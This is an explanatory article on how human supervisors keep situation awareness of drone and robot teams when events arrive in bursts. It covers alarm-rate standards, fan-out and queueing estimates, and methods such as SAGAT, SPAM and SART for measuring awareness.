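# Human situation awareness of autonomous systems when events and alerts come quickly

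## Supervising autonomous systems and what the supervisor needs to know

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening in a changing situation, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Pilots speak of it as staying ahead of the airplane. A supervisor watches autonomous systems, such as robots, drones, driverless cars or software agents, and steps in when necessary. Supervisors also need situation awareness, although the machines make most of the decisions and one supervisor may have several machines to watch.

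In a river search, for example, one supervisor watches four drones on a screen. One drone drops lower and slows down, and a label beside its icon gives mist as the cause. Within seconds, another drone leaves its search pattern to follow a person that its camera software has picked out. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recorded missions of this kind, each about 90 seconds long, to 78 crowd workers and seven people with drone experience. When a single drone reacted correctly to mist, every viewer knew what it had done and why. When two drones changed behaviour together, 64% of the crowd workers followed both changes with the better of two display designs, and 48% with the other. The crowd workers complained most often about speed, and one wrote that the drones were doing separate things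 "too quickly for me to understand". Each crowd worker saw only one of five videos, so the percentages come from small groups, and nobody in the study had a mission to run. Even so, the drop in understanding was large given that viewers had only two events to follow.

### Approving first, or watching and stepping in

Under human-in-the-loop control, a person approves each action before the machine carries it out. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) places this at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of autonomy. The four drones are instead under human-on-the-loop supervision, in which they act first and then report, while the supervisor sets goals, watches and intervenes. The supervisor can intervene by giving a new plan, overriding a decision, withdrawing a permission or taking manual control for a time.

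A single permission can determine whether a drone waits for human approval or acts while a person supervises. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a search system developed with firefighters. At a low level of autonomy, a drone needs a person to confirm a sighting before it starts tracking. At a higher level, it starts tracking at once and asks for confirmation while it does so. The supervisor can change the setting during the flight, for instance by revoking the permission in weather that the vision software wasn't suitably trained for. One mission may well mix both arrangements, since a drone that normally acts alone still has to ask for help when it can't find a clear path.

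When the supervisor falls behind, drones that wait for approval stand idle, and their requests form a visible queue. If drones act first, there is no queue, and a mistaken action continues until somebody notices it. Giving approval also informs the supervisor, since someone who has just approved a descent knows that the drone is low and why. A supervisor on the loop must get that knowledge elsewhere, usually from the display.

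### Which drone changed, why, and what it will do next

Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness are the usual way to describe what the supervisor has to know. Perception (level 1) means noticing that drone 1 has descended and that drone 3 has left its search pattern. Comprehension (level 2) means understanding how those changes affect the search. Drone 1 will cover its stretch of river slowly, and drone 3 may have found the person they are looking for, but no drone is now searching the stretch it left. Projection (level 3) means predicting how late drone 1 will finish, where drone 3 will be when its battery runs low, and whether another drone could reach it by then.

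A supervisor can fail at perception, comprehension or projection. *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Commercial Airline Pilots* (Endsley, Farley and colleagues, 1998) cites Endsley's earlier review of four years of accidents at major US airlines. Human error played a substantial part in 71% of the accidents she could classify, and 88% of those involved a problem with situation awareness. She identified 32 errors of awareness: 23 of perception, seven of comprehension and two of projection. A crew that never noticed a fact could not project anything from it, and Endsley presumably counted such a case as an error of perception. The low count for projection therefore doesn't show that projection is easy.

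Endsley and colleagues distinguish situation awareness from decision making because good awareness does not guarantee a good decision. A novice may understand the situation perfectly and not know what to do about it. Expertise does not prevent errors in awareness either, and an expert who misunderstands the situation can skillfully carry out the wrong procedure.

### The surroundings and the automation's reasoning

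A supervisor of an autonomous system needs to be aware of both the world and the automation, and may be aware of one without the other. The world includes the mist, the river and the person in the water. Awareness of the automation means knowing what the software has detected, what it is doing about it and why. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang split their on-screen explanations in the same way, into the event (mist), the action (fly lower and slower) and the reason (to see better).

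In one of their videos the report of mist was false. Six of the seven experienced viewers knew what both drones were doing. Only two detected that one of the drones was acting wrongly. The other four had a fair picture of the automation and a wrong picture of the weather, which they had taken over from the drone's report. (Accepting what an automated system says without checking it against available evidence is automation bias.)

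A person may also see the surroundings well enough but misjudge the machine. Wong and Seet give the example of Air France Flight 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. One of the less experienced pilots may have wrongly assumed that the automation would always keep the aircraft within its safe limits. Wong and Seet also warn that high levels of automation can hide the cause of a robot's behaviour even from a vigilant supervisor. They adopt a framework by Drury and colleagues in which the supervisor needs to know each robot's location, identity, activity, status and surroundings, as well as the progress of the whole mission. This checklist is useful, but it leaves out the reasons for the robot's behaviour, which a designer should add.

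### Events, alerts and bursts

An event is a change in a system or its surroundings that the supervisor may need to know about. An alert is a signal that draws the supervisor's attention to an event. An event can occur without an alert, as when there is mist but no drone detects it. An alert can also be wrong, as the false report of mist was.

The event rate is the number of events reaching one supervisor per unit of time. A burst is several events so close together that one arrives before the supervisor has dealt with the previous one. Whether two events form a burst therefore depends on how long the supervisor takes to handle the first, as well as on the time between them. Two events 20 seconds apart form a burst if the first takes 30 seconds to check, but not if it takes 10. An average rate doesn't show whether events come in bursts. Twelve events an hour could mean one every five minutes,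 or none for 58 minutes and then all twelve in the last two.

The number of robots affects the supervisor's workload. Among the experiments that Wong and Seet review, Adams found significantly higher workload with four robots than with fewer, and Trouvain and Wolf found a significant rise at eight. Each robot adds something to remember, and a supervisor who switches attention to another robot needs time to work out where it is and what it has been doing.

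The event rate adds to workload separately from the number of drones, because four drones may produce almost no events in clear weather and a constant stream of them in patchy mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang had crowd workers rate workload on a version of NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. The median was 66 and 72.5 in the two videos with one event, and 86 and 84.5 in two videos with simultaneous events. It was 74 in another video that also had two events but did not require viewers to look back and forth between map and video. So the effort of checking an event also adds to workload, at least for people watching recordings.

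Then there is the time available to respond. Two failing batteries with ten minutes in hand are a chore, whereas with 40 seconds in hand the supervisor may lose a drone. Breslow and colleagues, whose model Wong and Seet describe, built this into earlier work on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. Their model takes account of the time available for fixing a robot's problem, the time the fix takes, the time the supervisor needs to realise that the robot requires attention, and the time that unrelated manual work takes up. In the simplest case the supervisor succeeds only if

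time to notice + time to finish other work + time to fix ≤ time available.

Adding robots, raising the event rate or shortening the deadline can each violate this inequality, and each problem has a different remedy. For example, reducing the number of robots will not help much if the supervisor has only ten seconds to respond to the one that remains.

### Listing what the supervisor must know

Endsley's method, goal-directed task analysis, starts from the person's goals rather than from the data that the drones can send. The analyst breaks these goals into subgoals, identifies the decisions each subgoal requires, and lists the facts needed for each decision at all three levels of situation awareness. Endsley and colleagues did this for airline pilots by interviewing two of them over many sessions, then sending the draft to ten others, of whom six replied. The researchers asked what a pilot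 would ideally want to know, whether or not any instrument supplied it, and left out fixed knowledge such as procedures.

The list of what the supervisor needs to know runs to many pages, and a display should not show all of it at once. For some subgoals, the supervisor only needs to know that everything is working. But the supervisor cannot ignore any subgoal completely, because a secondary one may become the most important. In December 1978, the crew of a DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, while they dealt with a landing-gear problem. The captain failed to recognise that fuel was running low, despite indications from his crew. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

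Agrawal and colleagues offer 17 questions to ask the people who will use a drone system. They include what triggers an intervention, what an explanation has to contain, when a person might overrule the machine, and which decisions could follow a fixed rule instead. The questions are sensible, but at the time of publication the team had applied them only to notes from earlier sessions with firefighters.

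When events come quickly, a list of what the supervisor needs to know should also state how recent each fact must be and how long the supervisor has to act on it. The pilots' list already contains both ideas, in the timeliness of weather information and in the "projected time available on current fuel". If a drone's battery is failing, for example, the supervisor needs a recent battery reading and needs to know how much time is left to act.

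Suppose that drone 3 reports a low battery while following a person in the river. In Agrawal and colleagues' system, the drone first asks the others for a replacement and later flies home by itself. The supervisor may overrule the choice of replacement, or forbid the return if the task is critical. To use invented figures, suppose the drone has nine minutes of flight left when it measures its battery. Home is four minutes away and one minute is kept in reserve, so the drone must leave within four minutes. The nearest replacement needs two and a half minutes to arrive, so it must set off within one and a half minutes to keep the person in view throughout. The supervisor reads the report 30 seconds after the measurement.

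| Decision | Facts needed | How fresh | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the report true? | Charge, how fast it is falling, recent readings for comparison | 5 seconds | Under 1 min, as the next decision depends on it |
| Which drone takes over? | Position, charge and present task of the other three; which one the software has selected, and whether it may go without approval | 10 seconds | 1 min |
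| Should drone 3 go home or stay? | Minutes of flight left, minutes to get home in this wind, condition of the person, arrival time of the rescue boat | 10 seconds for the battery, 1 minute for the boat | 3 min 30 s |
| If it cannot get home, where should it land? | Nearest landing pad (here one minute away), people and no-fly zones on the way | 1 minute | 6 min 30 s |

A low-battery alert that shows a percentage gives the supervisor almost none of this information. Wong and Seet repeat Endsley's advice to show fuel as remaining flight time or range, so that the supervisor doesn't have to calculate it. The margin in the table is only one minute. If the supervisor first spends 40 seconds on drone 1 and its mist, 20 seconds remain to choose a replacement. A headwind that adds a minute to the flight home uses up the whole margin before the supervisor has read the report. Readings also need to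 be more recent when there is less time to act. A reading that is 30 seconds old is harmless with ten minutes left but useless with half a minute left.

The supervisor also needs to know what will happen if nobody intervenes. This alert can wait if the drones have permission to arrange the handover themselves. Otherwise, drone 3 will return home on time and leave the person unwatched.

### Why more automation can lower workload and awareness together

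Automating more is the obvious response to a thin margin, but some of the work it takes away also kept the supervisor informed. Someone who plots a drone's route has to look at where the drone is. If an automated planner plots the route instead, the supervisor is spared the effort and no longer has to look at the map, but still needs to know where the drone is. Endsley and colleagues point out that a pilot using an autopilot is still responsible for the course and must also know the state of the autopilot.

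The experimental evidence is more mixed than this argument suggests. *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, a 2011 review by Lewis and Sycara, covers a series of simulated searches in which people looked for victims through robots' cameras and marked them on a map. To place a mark correctly, a participant has to combine the robot's position, the direction it faces, the angle of its camera and nearby landmarks. Lewis and Sycara therefore treat accurate marking as a sign of good awareness.

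In one experiment, 45 people worked with four, eight and twelve robots. Compared with participants who also had to steer, those whose robots followed a pre-recorded route found more victims, marked them more accurately and reported lower workload. In another experiment, 60 two-person teams each controlled 24 robots, and teams with automatic path planning again found more victims and marked them more accurately. On these measures, automation lowered workload and, if anything, raised awareness.

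With automatic planning, participants marked victims on the map sooner after they appeared on camera. But once participants had selected a robot, those who steered by hand placed the mark faster, which suggests that they already knew where the robot was and which way it was facing. Lewis and Sycara suggest that automatic planning shifted attention from the map to the camera pictures, so participants knew more about the pictures and less about the map. They also allow that the lower workload may simply have left more time for careful marking.

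Automating the camera work had worse results. Instead of providing live video, the robots took panoramas at chosen stops, which participants could search whenever they had time. Participants marked victims' locations less accurately with the panoramas, both in a first experiment with four robots and in a follow-up with up to twelve. One explanation is that they lost situation awareness. Another is that people with live video could drive closer to a victim and judge the distance better.

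None of these experiments used a direct measure of awareness such as SAGAT or SPAM, which ask people questions about the situation, or SART, which tries to measure awareness through self-ratings. A study by Riley and Strater, described by Wong and Seet, did score awareness by level, and people who drove two robots entirely by remote control scored significantly higher on projection than people whose robots had more autonomy. Together, the experiments suggest that automation weakens awareness of whatever the supervisor no longer has to handle, a loss that a low workload rating will not reveal. They do not support a general rule that automation destroys awareness.

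Before automating a function, a designer can go through the list of information needs and mark the facts that supervisors now learn by doing the job themselves. If the drones choose their own replacement for drone 3, for example, the supervisor has no reason to look up where the other three are, so the display has to show their positions before the next battery fails.

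## Estimating how many events will come and how many one supervisor can handle

Whether one supervisor can keep up with a group of drones depends on how often events arrive and how long each one takes to handle. A designer can measure both before the system goes into service, using logs from trials or from a similar system. Estimates based on these figures are rough, and researchers have found some to be far from what people managed. But they take little work, and a designer can use them to rule out some designs immediately.

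### Reading an event log

An event log should record the time of each event, the robot involved, the type of event and, if possible, the cause. It should also cover events that raised no alert and the supervisor's other work, such as radio calls, because that work takes time too.

In an invented log of a river search, four drones produce 20 events between 14:00 and 15:00. The first four come about six minutes apart, the next 13 arrive between 14:26:00 and 14:33:30, and the last three come about seven minutes apart.

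| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean rate | 20 an hour, or 3.3 per 10 minutes |
| Busiest 10 minutes by the clock (14:20 to 14:30) | 8 events |
| Busiest 10 minutes in a sliding window | 13 events |
| Mean gap between events | 2 min 44 s |
| Median gap between events | 50 s |
| Events in the burst with a common cause (one bank of mist) | 10 of 13 |

The sliding-window peak is the highest number of events in any 10-minute window that starts at an event. Counting in fixed clock periods misses this peak here because the boundary at 14:30 splits the burst.

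If each event takes the supervisor 60 seconds, the hour's 20 events take 20 minutes, and utilisation (the share of the supervisor's time spent handling events) is only 33%. But 12 of the 19 gaps between events are shorter than 60 seconds, all of them in the burst, so the supervisor works without a break from the first event of the burst at 14:26 until 14:39. The last event of the burst waits four and a half minutes, which is too long if it is a failing battery that needs a decision within one minute.

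The mean rate doesn't show this because it spreads the 13 events over the whole hour, and the supervisor can't use the quiet minutes before 14:26 to handle events that come later. An Australian gas plant had the same problem on a larger scale. Explosions there in 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. According to HPOG, an oil and gas industry human-performance group, the plant's control room received 300 to 400 alarms a day, or about one every four minutes. During one incident it received 8,500 alarms at 12 a minute, about 50 times the average rate. The operators were already in the habit of ignoring alarms at the ordinary rate.

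Events with a common cause are worth counting separately. If the drones' events were random and independent, at an average of 3.3 per 10 minutes, the chance of 13 or more in any 10 minutes would be about 1 in 20,000. A count that high therefore suggests that the events are connected. Sorting them by place, sensor, radio link and software version often shows the connection. In this log, a single bank of mist reached all four drones, and each drone generated several events, such as reporting the mist, slowing down and falling behind schedule.

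Eight drones in the same mist would produce about 20 such events instead of ten. Adding robots therefore makes each burst longer and raises the mean rate. A burst can also be far larger than any in the log. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, with a backlog of requests from its cars. A log recorded in clear weather will contain no events caused by mist. The designer has to list such causes separately and estimate how many robots each would affect at once.

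### The alarm limits of process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have had numerical limits on alarms for more than 25 years. A major reason was an accident at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. Lightning disturbed several units, and the staff spent the morning trying to steady the plant. Early in the afternoon, escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people.

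The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated the accident. Its case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists several causes. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. The screens gave no overview of the process. Somebody had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and the staff kept the unit running when they should have shut it down. Too many alarms also made the operators' response less effective. According to the full investigation report, published in 1997, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Split evenly, that would have been about 125 alarms per operator in 10 minutes.

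Because there were so many other faults, it is unclear whether fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion. But HSE's 1998 research report concluded that the problems seen at Milford Haven were widespread in industry, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Bransby and Jenkinson (1998) also surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for HSE and reported the results in *Alarming performance*.

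EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, drew heavily on that research for its guide EEMUA 191, first published in 1999. Honeywell (2005), which makes control systems, gives the guide's two limits for one operator:

- On average, fewer than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation.
- Fewer than 10 alarms per 10 minutes after a plant upset.

The international standard IEC 62682 is almost identical. According to a comparison by the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021), its limits are one alarm per 10 minutes in normal operation and fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes of an abnormal situation. The American standard, ISA-18.2, is one source for the usual definition of an alarm flood. The IChemE Safety Centre defines a flood as beginning when the rate rises above 10 alarms in 10 minutes and ending when it falls below five. Because the threshold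 for ending is lower, a rate that hovers around 10 counts as one long flood rather than several short ones.

The invented river log exceeds both limits if every event raises an alert. Its mean of 3.3 events per 10 minutes is more than three times the steady rate, and its burst of 13 is an alert flood.

Emerson, another maker of control systems, says the targets in all three publications rest largely on what the companies on the committees had found practical. One of these targets is a long-term maximum of 12 alarms an hour. Emerson calls the figures a reasonable starting point and advises plants to also survey their own operators. After EEMUA published its limits, people questioned the one for upsets in particular. According to Honeywell, Reising, Downs and Bayn (2004) examined it with two models of human performance, and the results of both suggested that a limit of 10 alarms in 10 minutes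 was reasonable.

*Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010) later tested how people handled alarms in a simulated control room for liquid pipelines. Performance fell severely between 10 and 20 alarms per 10 minutes. Control Global's *How to Build a Better Operator* reports that the participants in the first experiments were university students, who did equally well at one, two, five and ten alarms per 10-minute run. Uhack recommends no more than one alarm a minute. At 20 alarms per 10 minutes, the type of display also made a significant difference, so the rate people can handle depends partly on the display.

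Professionals coped with more alarms. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) tested pipeline operators in one-hour simulations with 15, 20, 25 or 30 alarms per 10 minutes. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* reports results, which appear to come from the same research, that professionals took 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest, and that a queue began to form at 30 alarms per 10 minutes. If those figures are handling times, the queue was unavoidable, because 30 alarms at 26 seconds each take 13 minutes to handle.

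The experiments support 10 alarms in 10 minutes as a cautious limit for simple alarms, but real alarms may not be simple. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, an operator can deal with several stopped pumps in 10 minutes, because each one only has to be restarted or replaced by starting the spare. The same operator can perhaps deal with only a few high tank levels in an hour, because the cause may have to be worked out. The magazine considers 10 alarms in 10 minutes possible for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

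For this reason, a designer of drone supervision shouldn't copy the limit of ten alarms in 10 minutes. At 19 to 26 seconds each, ten alarms take up about three to four of those minutes. If a drone event takes 60 seconds, ten events take up all 10 minutes and leave the supervisor no time to watch anything else. To keep the same margin, the limit would have to be three or four drone events in 10 minutes.

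### Deriving fan-out from neglect time and interaction time

Researchers in robotics have usually counted robots instead of alarms, the unit used in process plants. Olsen and Wood (2004) estimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise at once, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor must attend to the robot before leaving it alone again, including the time to understand its situation, decide what to do and enter the command.

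Suppose there are N identical robots and the supervisor helps each in turn. After leaving the first robot, the supervisor spends IT on each of the other N − 1 robots before returning. The first robot must therefore be able to work alone for at least that long:

(N − 1) × IT ≤ NT

so the largest number of robots is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1.

A robot that can work alone for 30 minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 31. If the robots differ, each one's neglect time must be at least the sum of the other robots' interaction times.

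Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested the formula on 12 people, who sent simulated robots into a maze to collect objects. To pick up an object, they had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a video. Each session lasted eight minutes. Participants scored a point for every object brought out of the maze and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end.

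The average times, in seconds, were as follows. The last three rows are calculated from them.

| | 2 robots | 4 robots | 6 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction time | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.8 | 15.7 |
| Neglect time | 22.3 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 52.2 |
| Time a robot waited for help | 8.7 | 26.9 | 45.0 | 67.6 |
| Fan-out without waiting time | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Fan-out with waiting time | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
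| Supervisor's utilisation | 74% | 84% | 90% | 93% |

Participants did best with four to six robots. They collected more objects as the team grew to six, and no more with eight, while the number of robots lost rose sharply between four and six. The simple formula gave anything from about two robots to just over four, depending on which team size supplied the measurements. (Crandall and Cummings report 2.45 for the two-robot team, whereas the averages in their table give 2.2.)

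The estimate varies mainly because the study measured neglect time as the time until a robot reached its goal or the participant returned to it, whichever came first. With two robots, participants had time to spare and often returned early, so the robots appeared to need attention sooner than they did. With eight robots, participants rarely returned early, so the figure mostly shows how long a robot took to reach its goal. A designer who measures neglect time in a small trial with an attentive supervisor will therefore underestimate fan-out. It is better to measure how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, provided that nobody gets hurt, and to define "unacceptable" in advance.

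Participants who found cities faster scored higher, with a correlation of about −0.72 between search time and score. A quicker way to recognise objects would probably have helped them more than an extra robot.

Fan-out is thus not a fixed human limit. *How Many Robots Is Too Many?* (Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski, 2024) reviewed 35 non-military studies of one person working with several robots. Two of them put fan-out at nine, compared with the plateau at six in the maze. The review found few studies that looked for the point at which adding robots stops helping.

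### Adding the time that robots spend waiting

The simple formula holds only if each robot needs help at exactly the moment when the supervisor is free. In practice, robots wait. Cummings and colleagues added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another robot, hasn't noticed that it needs help, or is still working out what to do while the robot's performance stays poor. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that including these waits reduced the estimated number of vehicles one person can handle by 36 to 67%.

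In the maze experiment, the reduction was 18% with measurements from two robots and 62% with measurements from eight. The new estimates were consistent but too low. They were below two robots, although participants did best with four to six. One reason is that waiting time partly results from having too many robots. The average wait was nine seconds with two robots and 68 seconds with eight. If a designer uses the wait measured in an overloaded team, the formula's result reflects that overload rather than the best team size.

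Waiting also does less harm in some tasks than in others. With six robots, each spent about 43% of its time waiting, and the team still collected more objects than with four. With eight robots, each waited half the time, so on average about four were doing something useful. A wait that only wastes time for a robot in a maze may cause a drone with a failing battery to crash. The formula doesn't account for this difference, so the designer has to decide how much waiting is acceptable and then calculate how long the robots will wait.

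### Calculating the wait with a queue

Suppose that 20 robots each ask for help once every 30 minutes on average, and one supervisor handles the requests in order of arrival, spending one minute on each. The supervisor receives 20/30, or 0.67, requests a minute, so utilisation is 67%. The fan-out estimate without waiting allowed 31 such robots, so 20 seems manageable.

Assume that requests arrive at random and that handling times vary randomly about their mean, with many short ones and a few long ones. Let S be the mean handling time, L the mean number of requests waiting or in hand, and W the mean time from the arrival of a request to its completion. A new request finds L others ahead of it on average, and each needs S on average. It then needs S itself:

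W = S + L × S.

The mean number of requests present also equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, a result known as Little's law. Arrival rate times S is utilisation, so L × S = utilisation × W. Putting this into the first equation gives W = S / (1 − utilisation). Subtracting the handling time itself leaves

mean wait = S × utilisation / (1 − utilisation).

With S at one minute and utilisation at two thirds, the mean wait is 2 minutes.

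Suppose the supervisor also needs 20 seconds at each request to re-orient after switching from another robot, so that each request takes 80 seconds. Utilisation rises from 67% to 89%, and the mean wait rises from 2 minutes to about 10.7. The supervisor's spare time, which is needed to clear the backlog after several requests arrive close together, falls from a third to a ninth.

The average also doesn't show how many requests wait a long time, which matters when there is a deadline. About 13% of requests wait more than five minutes in the 60-second case, and 59% do in the 80-second case.

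If a common cause makes all twenty robots request help at once, the last one waits 19 minutes, or more than 25 minutes if re-orienting time is included. Utilisation over that half hour is still only 67% in the 60-second case.

Each assumption behind these figures distorts them in its own way.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, so it allows for bursts that happen by chance. It underestimates waits when a common cause, such as mist or a lost radio link, affects many robots together. Waits would be shorter than the formula gives if the software spaced the requests evenly. If one request arrived exactly every 90 seconds and each took exactly 60 seconds to handle, none would have to wait.

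**Variable handling times.** If every request took the same time but still arrived at random, the mean waits would halve, to 1 minute and about 5.3 minutes. If most requests took a few seconds and a few took a quarter of an hour, the waits would be longer than the formula gives, because requests behind a long one have to wait for it to finish. The designer therefore needs both the mean and the spread of handling times from the log.

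Handling time also changes with load. The pipeline professionals took longer on each alarm as alarms came faster, whereas participants in the maze study spent slightly less time on each robot as the team grew. A handling time measured in a quiet trial may therefore be too short or too long for a busy shift.

The formula keeps the arrival rate at 20 requests per half hour however many robots are already waiting, but a robot that has stopped to wait for approval would not ask again until it had been helped. If each robot's 30 minutes between requests count only time spent working, the mean wait for twenty such robots is about 1.3 minutes in the 60-second case and 2.9 minutes in the 80-second case, with utilisation at 62% and 78%. Re-orienting still more than doubles the wait, but the formula's 10.7 minutes greatly overstates it for these robots. The formula suits robots that act first and report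 afterwards, such as a drone that keeps producing events whether or not the supervisor has read the last one.

The figure of 10.7 minutes is also a long-run average, for a long shift with events arriving at a steady rate. A supervisor who starts with an empty queue at 89% utilisation takes hours to approach it, so a 30-minute trial could look acceptable.

How steeply the wait rises matters more than its exact length. Near 90% utilisation, a few more seconds per request or a couple of extra robots can add minutes to the wait. Designers should therefore calculate the wait using the longest plausible handling time, and analyse simultaneous requests separately.

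### Predicting overload before it happens

Breslow and colleagues (2014) modeled the time available in order to assess whether a short period ahead, such as the next two minutes, will be manageable. A supervisor cannot tell this from a mean wait. The model allows for several robots needing attention at once. As Bahodi and colleagues describe it, the model estimates how likely the supervisor is to fail to prevent damage to a vehicle, and the software can use that estimate to time its warnings.

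A simplified example, with invented figures, shows why such a prediction differs from an average. Three drones are flying towards danger, which they will reach in 60, 90 and 110 seconds. The supervisor needs 40 seconds to notice and correct each one. Working in order of urgency, the supervisor finishes after 40, 80 and 120 seconds, so the third correction comes ten seconds too late, even though the average workload over the hour may be low. Software that keeps adding up the remaining work in order of deadline can detect the shortfall at the start, while it can still make the third drone hold its position. A warning after 80 seconds would be of little use. Bahodi and colleagues report that Breslow's results also showed that late alerts lose their value.

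In Breslow's experiment, a threat appeared in a new place every four seconds and damaged any drone there. Similarly, in Bahodi and colleagues' experiment, another robot went off its route every five seconds, whether there were three robots or six. Spacing events evenly lets researchers study the number of robots without changing the number of events, and it prevents the queue that forms when several events occur together. But this also makes such an experiment a weak test of how well a model predicts overload in a burst. Designers who want to rely on such predictions should test them on a log that contains real bursts.

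### One supervisor with a hundred robots

People have supervised swarms of 100 robots in field exercises at army training sites for urban combat, as part of OFFSET, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA. By the calculations above, one person could not do this. If each robot asked for help every 30 minutes and each request took a minute, the supervisor would face more than three minutes of work every minute.

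In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) estimated the workload of one team's swarm commander during the final exercise, using an algorithm that combines five components of workload. The estimates frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions, often in difficult conditions.

The queue calculation gives the wrong answer here because the commander did not handle the robots one at a time. One order could send a whole group to surround a building, and the robots planned their own movements. In the queue, 100 robots would produce the same 67% utilisation as the twenty robots only if each needed a minute of help once every two and a half hours. A swarm can come close to this if its robots rarely need individual help and the commander can accept losing some of them, but a company with 100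 driverless taxis can't accept losing a car with a passenger inside.

When one order covers many robots, the designer should count the orders, the events that concern a whole group, and the robots that need individual supervision. The exercise shows that a commander from the team that developed the system can supervise on this scale, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary supervisor could do so on an ordinary shift. The frequent overload also suggests that the commander had little spare capacity for a burst of events.

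### Handling a request in time and understanding it

All of these estimates concern whether the supervisor gets to a request in time. A log can show that the supervisor opened a request after 20 seconds and answered it 15 seconds later, but not whether the supervisor noticed where the drone was, understood why it had sent the request or expected what it did next. The pipeline study measured response accuracy separately from how long operators took to acknowledge an alarm. An operator can acknowledge an alarm with one click, without knowing what it means.

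People under pressure also change how they work. Wong and Seet describe several ways of coping with too much work, such as settling for the first plan that seems likely to succeed or dropping tasks, occasionally important ones. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, participants who had to assign missiles to targets under time pressure chose poorer assignments, though they still met the mission's objectives. Such shortcuts can be sensible, but they also shorten the measured handling time, which makes the supervisor look less busy. The times alone don't show whether the slightly shorter interactions with larger teams in the maze came from efficiency or from less thorough checking.

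A supervisor who accepted the false report of mist, as most of the experienced viewers did, would have approved the drone's descent within seconds.

Suppose the supervisor of the twenty robots stops checking and approves every request after five seconds. Utilisation falls from 67% to about 6%, and the mean wait falls to less than a third of a second. Someone looking only at these figures would conclude that the supervisor could take on many more robots. Also logging which pictures and readings the supervisor opened before answering would at least reveal the approvals given without looking.

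## Measuring what the supervisor understood

A log can show which pictures the supervisor opened before approving a request, but researchers have to ask what the supervisor understood from them. The three usual methods are SAGAT, in which researchers hide the display before asking questions; SPAM, in which they leave it visible; and SART, in which supervisors rate their own awareness.

### SAGAT: stopping the task and asking from memory

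Endsley devised the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) for use in simulators. At a moment the supervisor can't predict, the researcher freezes the simulation, blanks the screens and asks a set of questions. In the river search they might include:

- Where is each drone? (perception)
- Which stretch of river is no drone searching? (comprehension)
- Which drone will have to fly home first? (projection)

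The supervisor answers from memory, and then the simulation resumes. The researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record at the freeze, allowing some tolerance, such as 100 metres for a position. The score is the percentage of correct answers for each question or each level of awareness.

SAGAT can miss anything the researcher didn't think to ask about, so the questions should come from a list of what the supervisor needs to know. It can also understate awareness. A supervisor who knows where to find a battery reading may sensibly not memorise it, and will get the question wrong once the screen is blank. SAGAT also requires freezing the task, which isn't possible with a real drone in flight.

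*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews from many fields, nevertheless recommends SAGAT as the best current practice. SAGAT has the most evidence of validity, and most other tools have little.

### SPAM: asking while the work goes on

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the simulation keeps running and the display stays visible. A signal indicates that a question is waiting. The supervisor accepts the question when ready, then reads and answers it, looking at the display if necessary.

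The researcher records two times. The time from the signal to acceptance roughly indicates workload, because a busy supervisor takes longer to accept the question. The time from the question to a correct answer measures awareness. A supervisor who already knows which drone is low on battery answers at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track has to search.

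A quick answer may therefore mean only that the display is easy to search. The supervisor may not have known that a battery was low until asked. SPAM also tends to lose data when they are most needed, during a burst of events, because the supervisor may not accept a question until the burst is over. Researchers should report unanswered questions as a result rather than leave them out.

### SART and NASA-TLX: asking for ratings

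The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that supervisors fill in after a trial. Its ten items fall into three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers how alert the person was, how well they concentrated and divided their attention, and how much mental capacity they had to spare. Understanding covers the quantity and quality of the information and how familiar the situation was. The total is

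SART = understanding + supply − demand,

where each term is the sum of its ratings.

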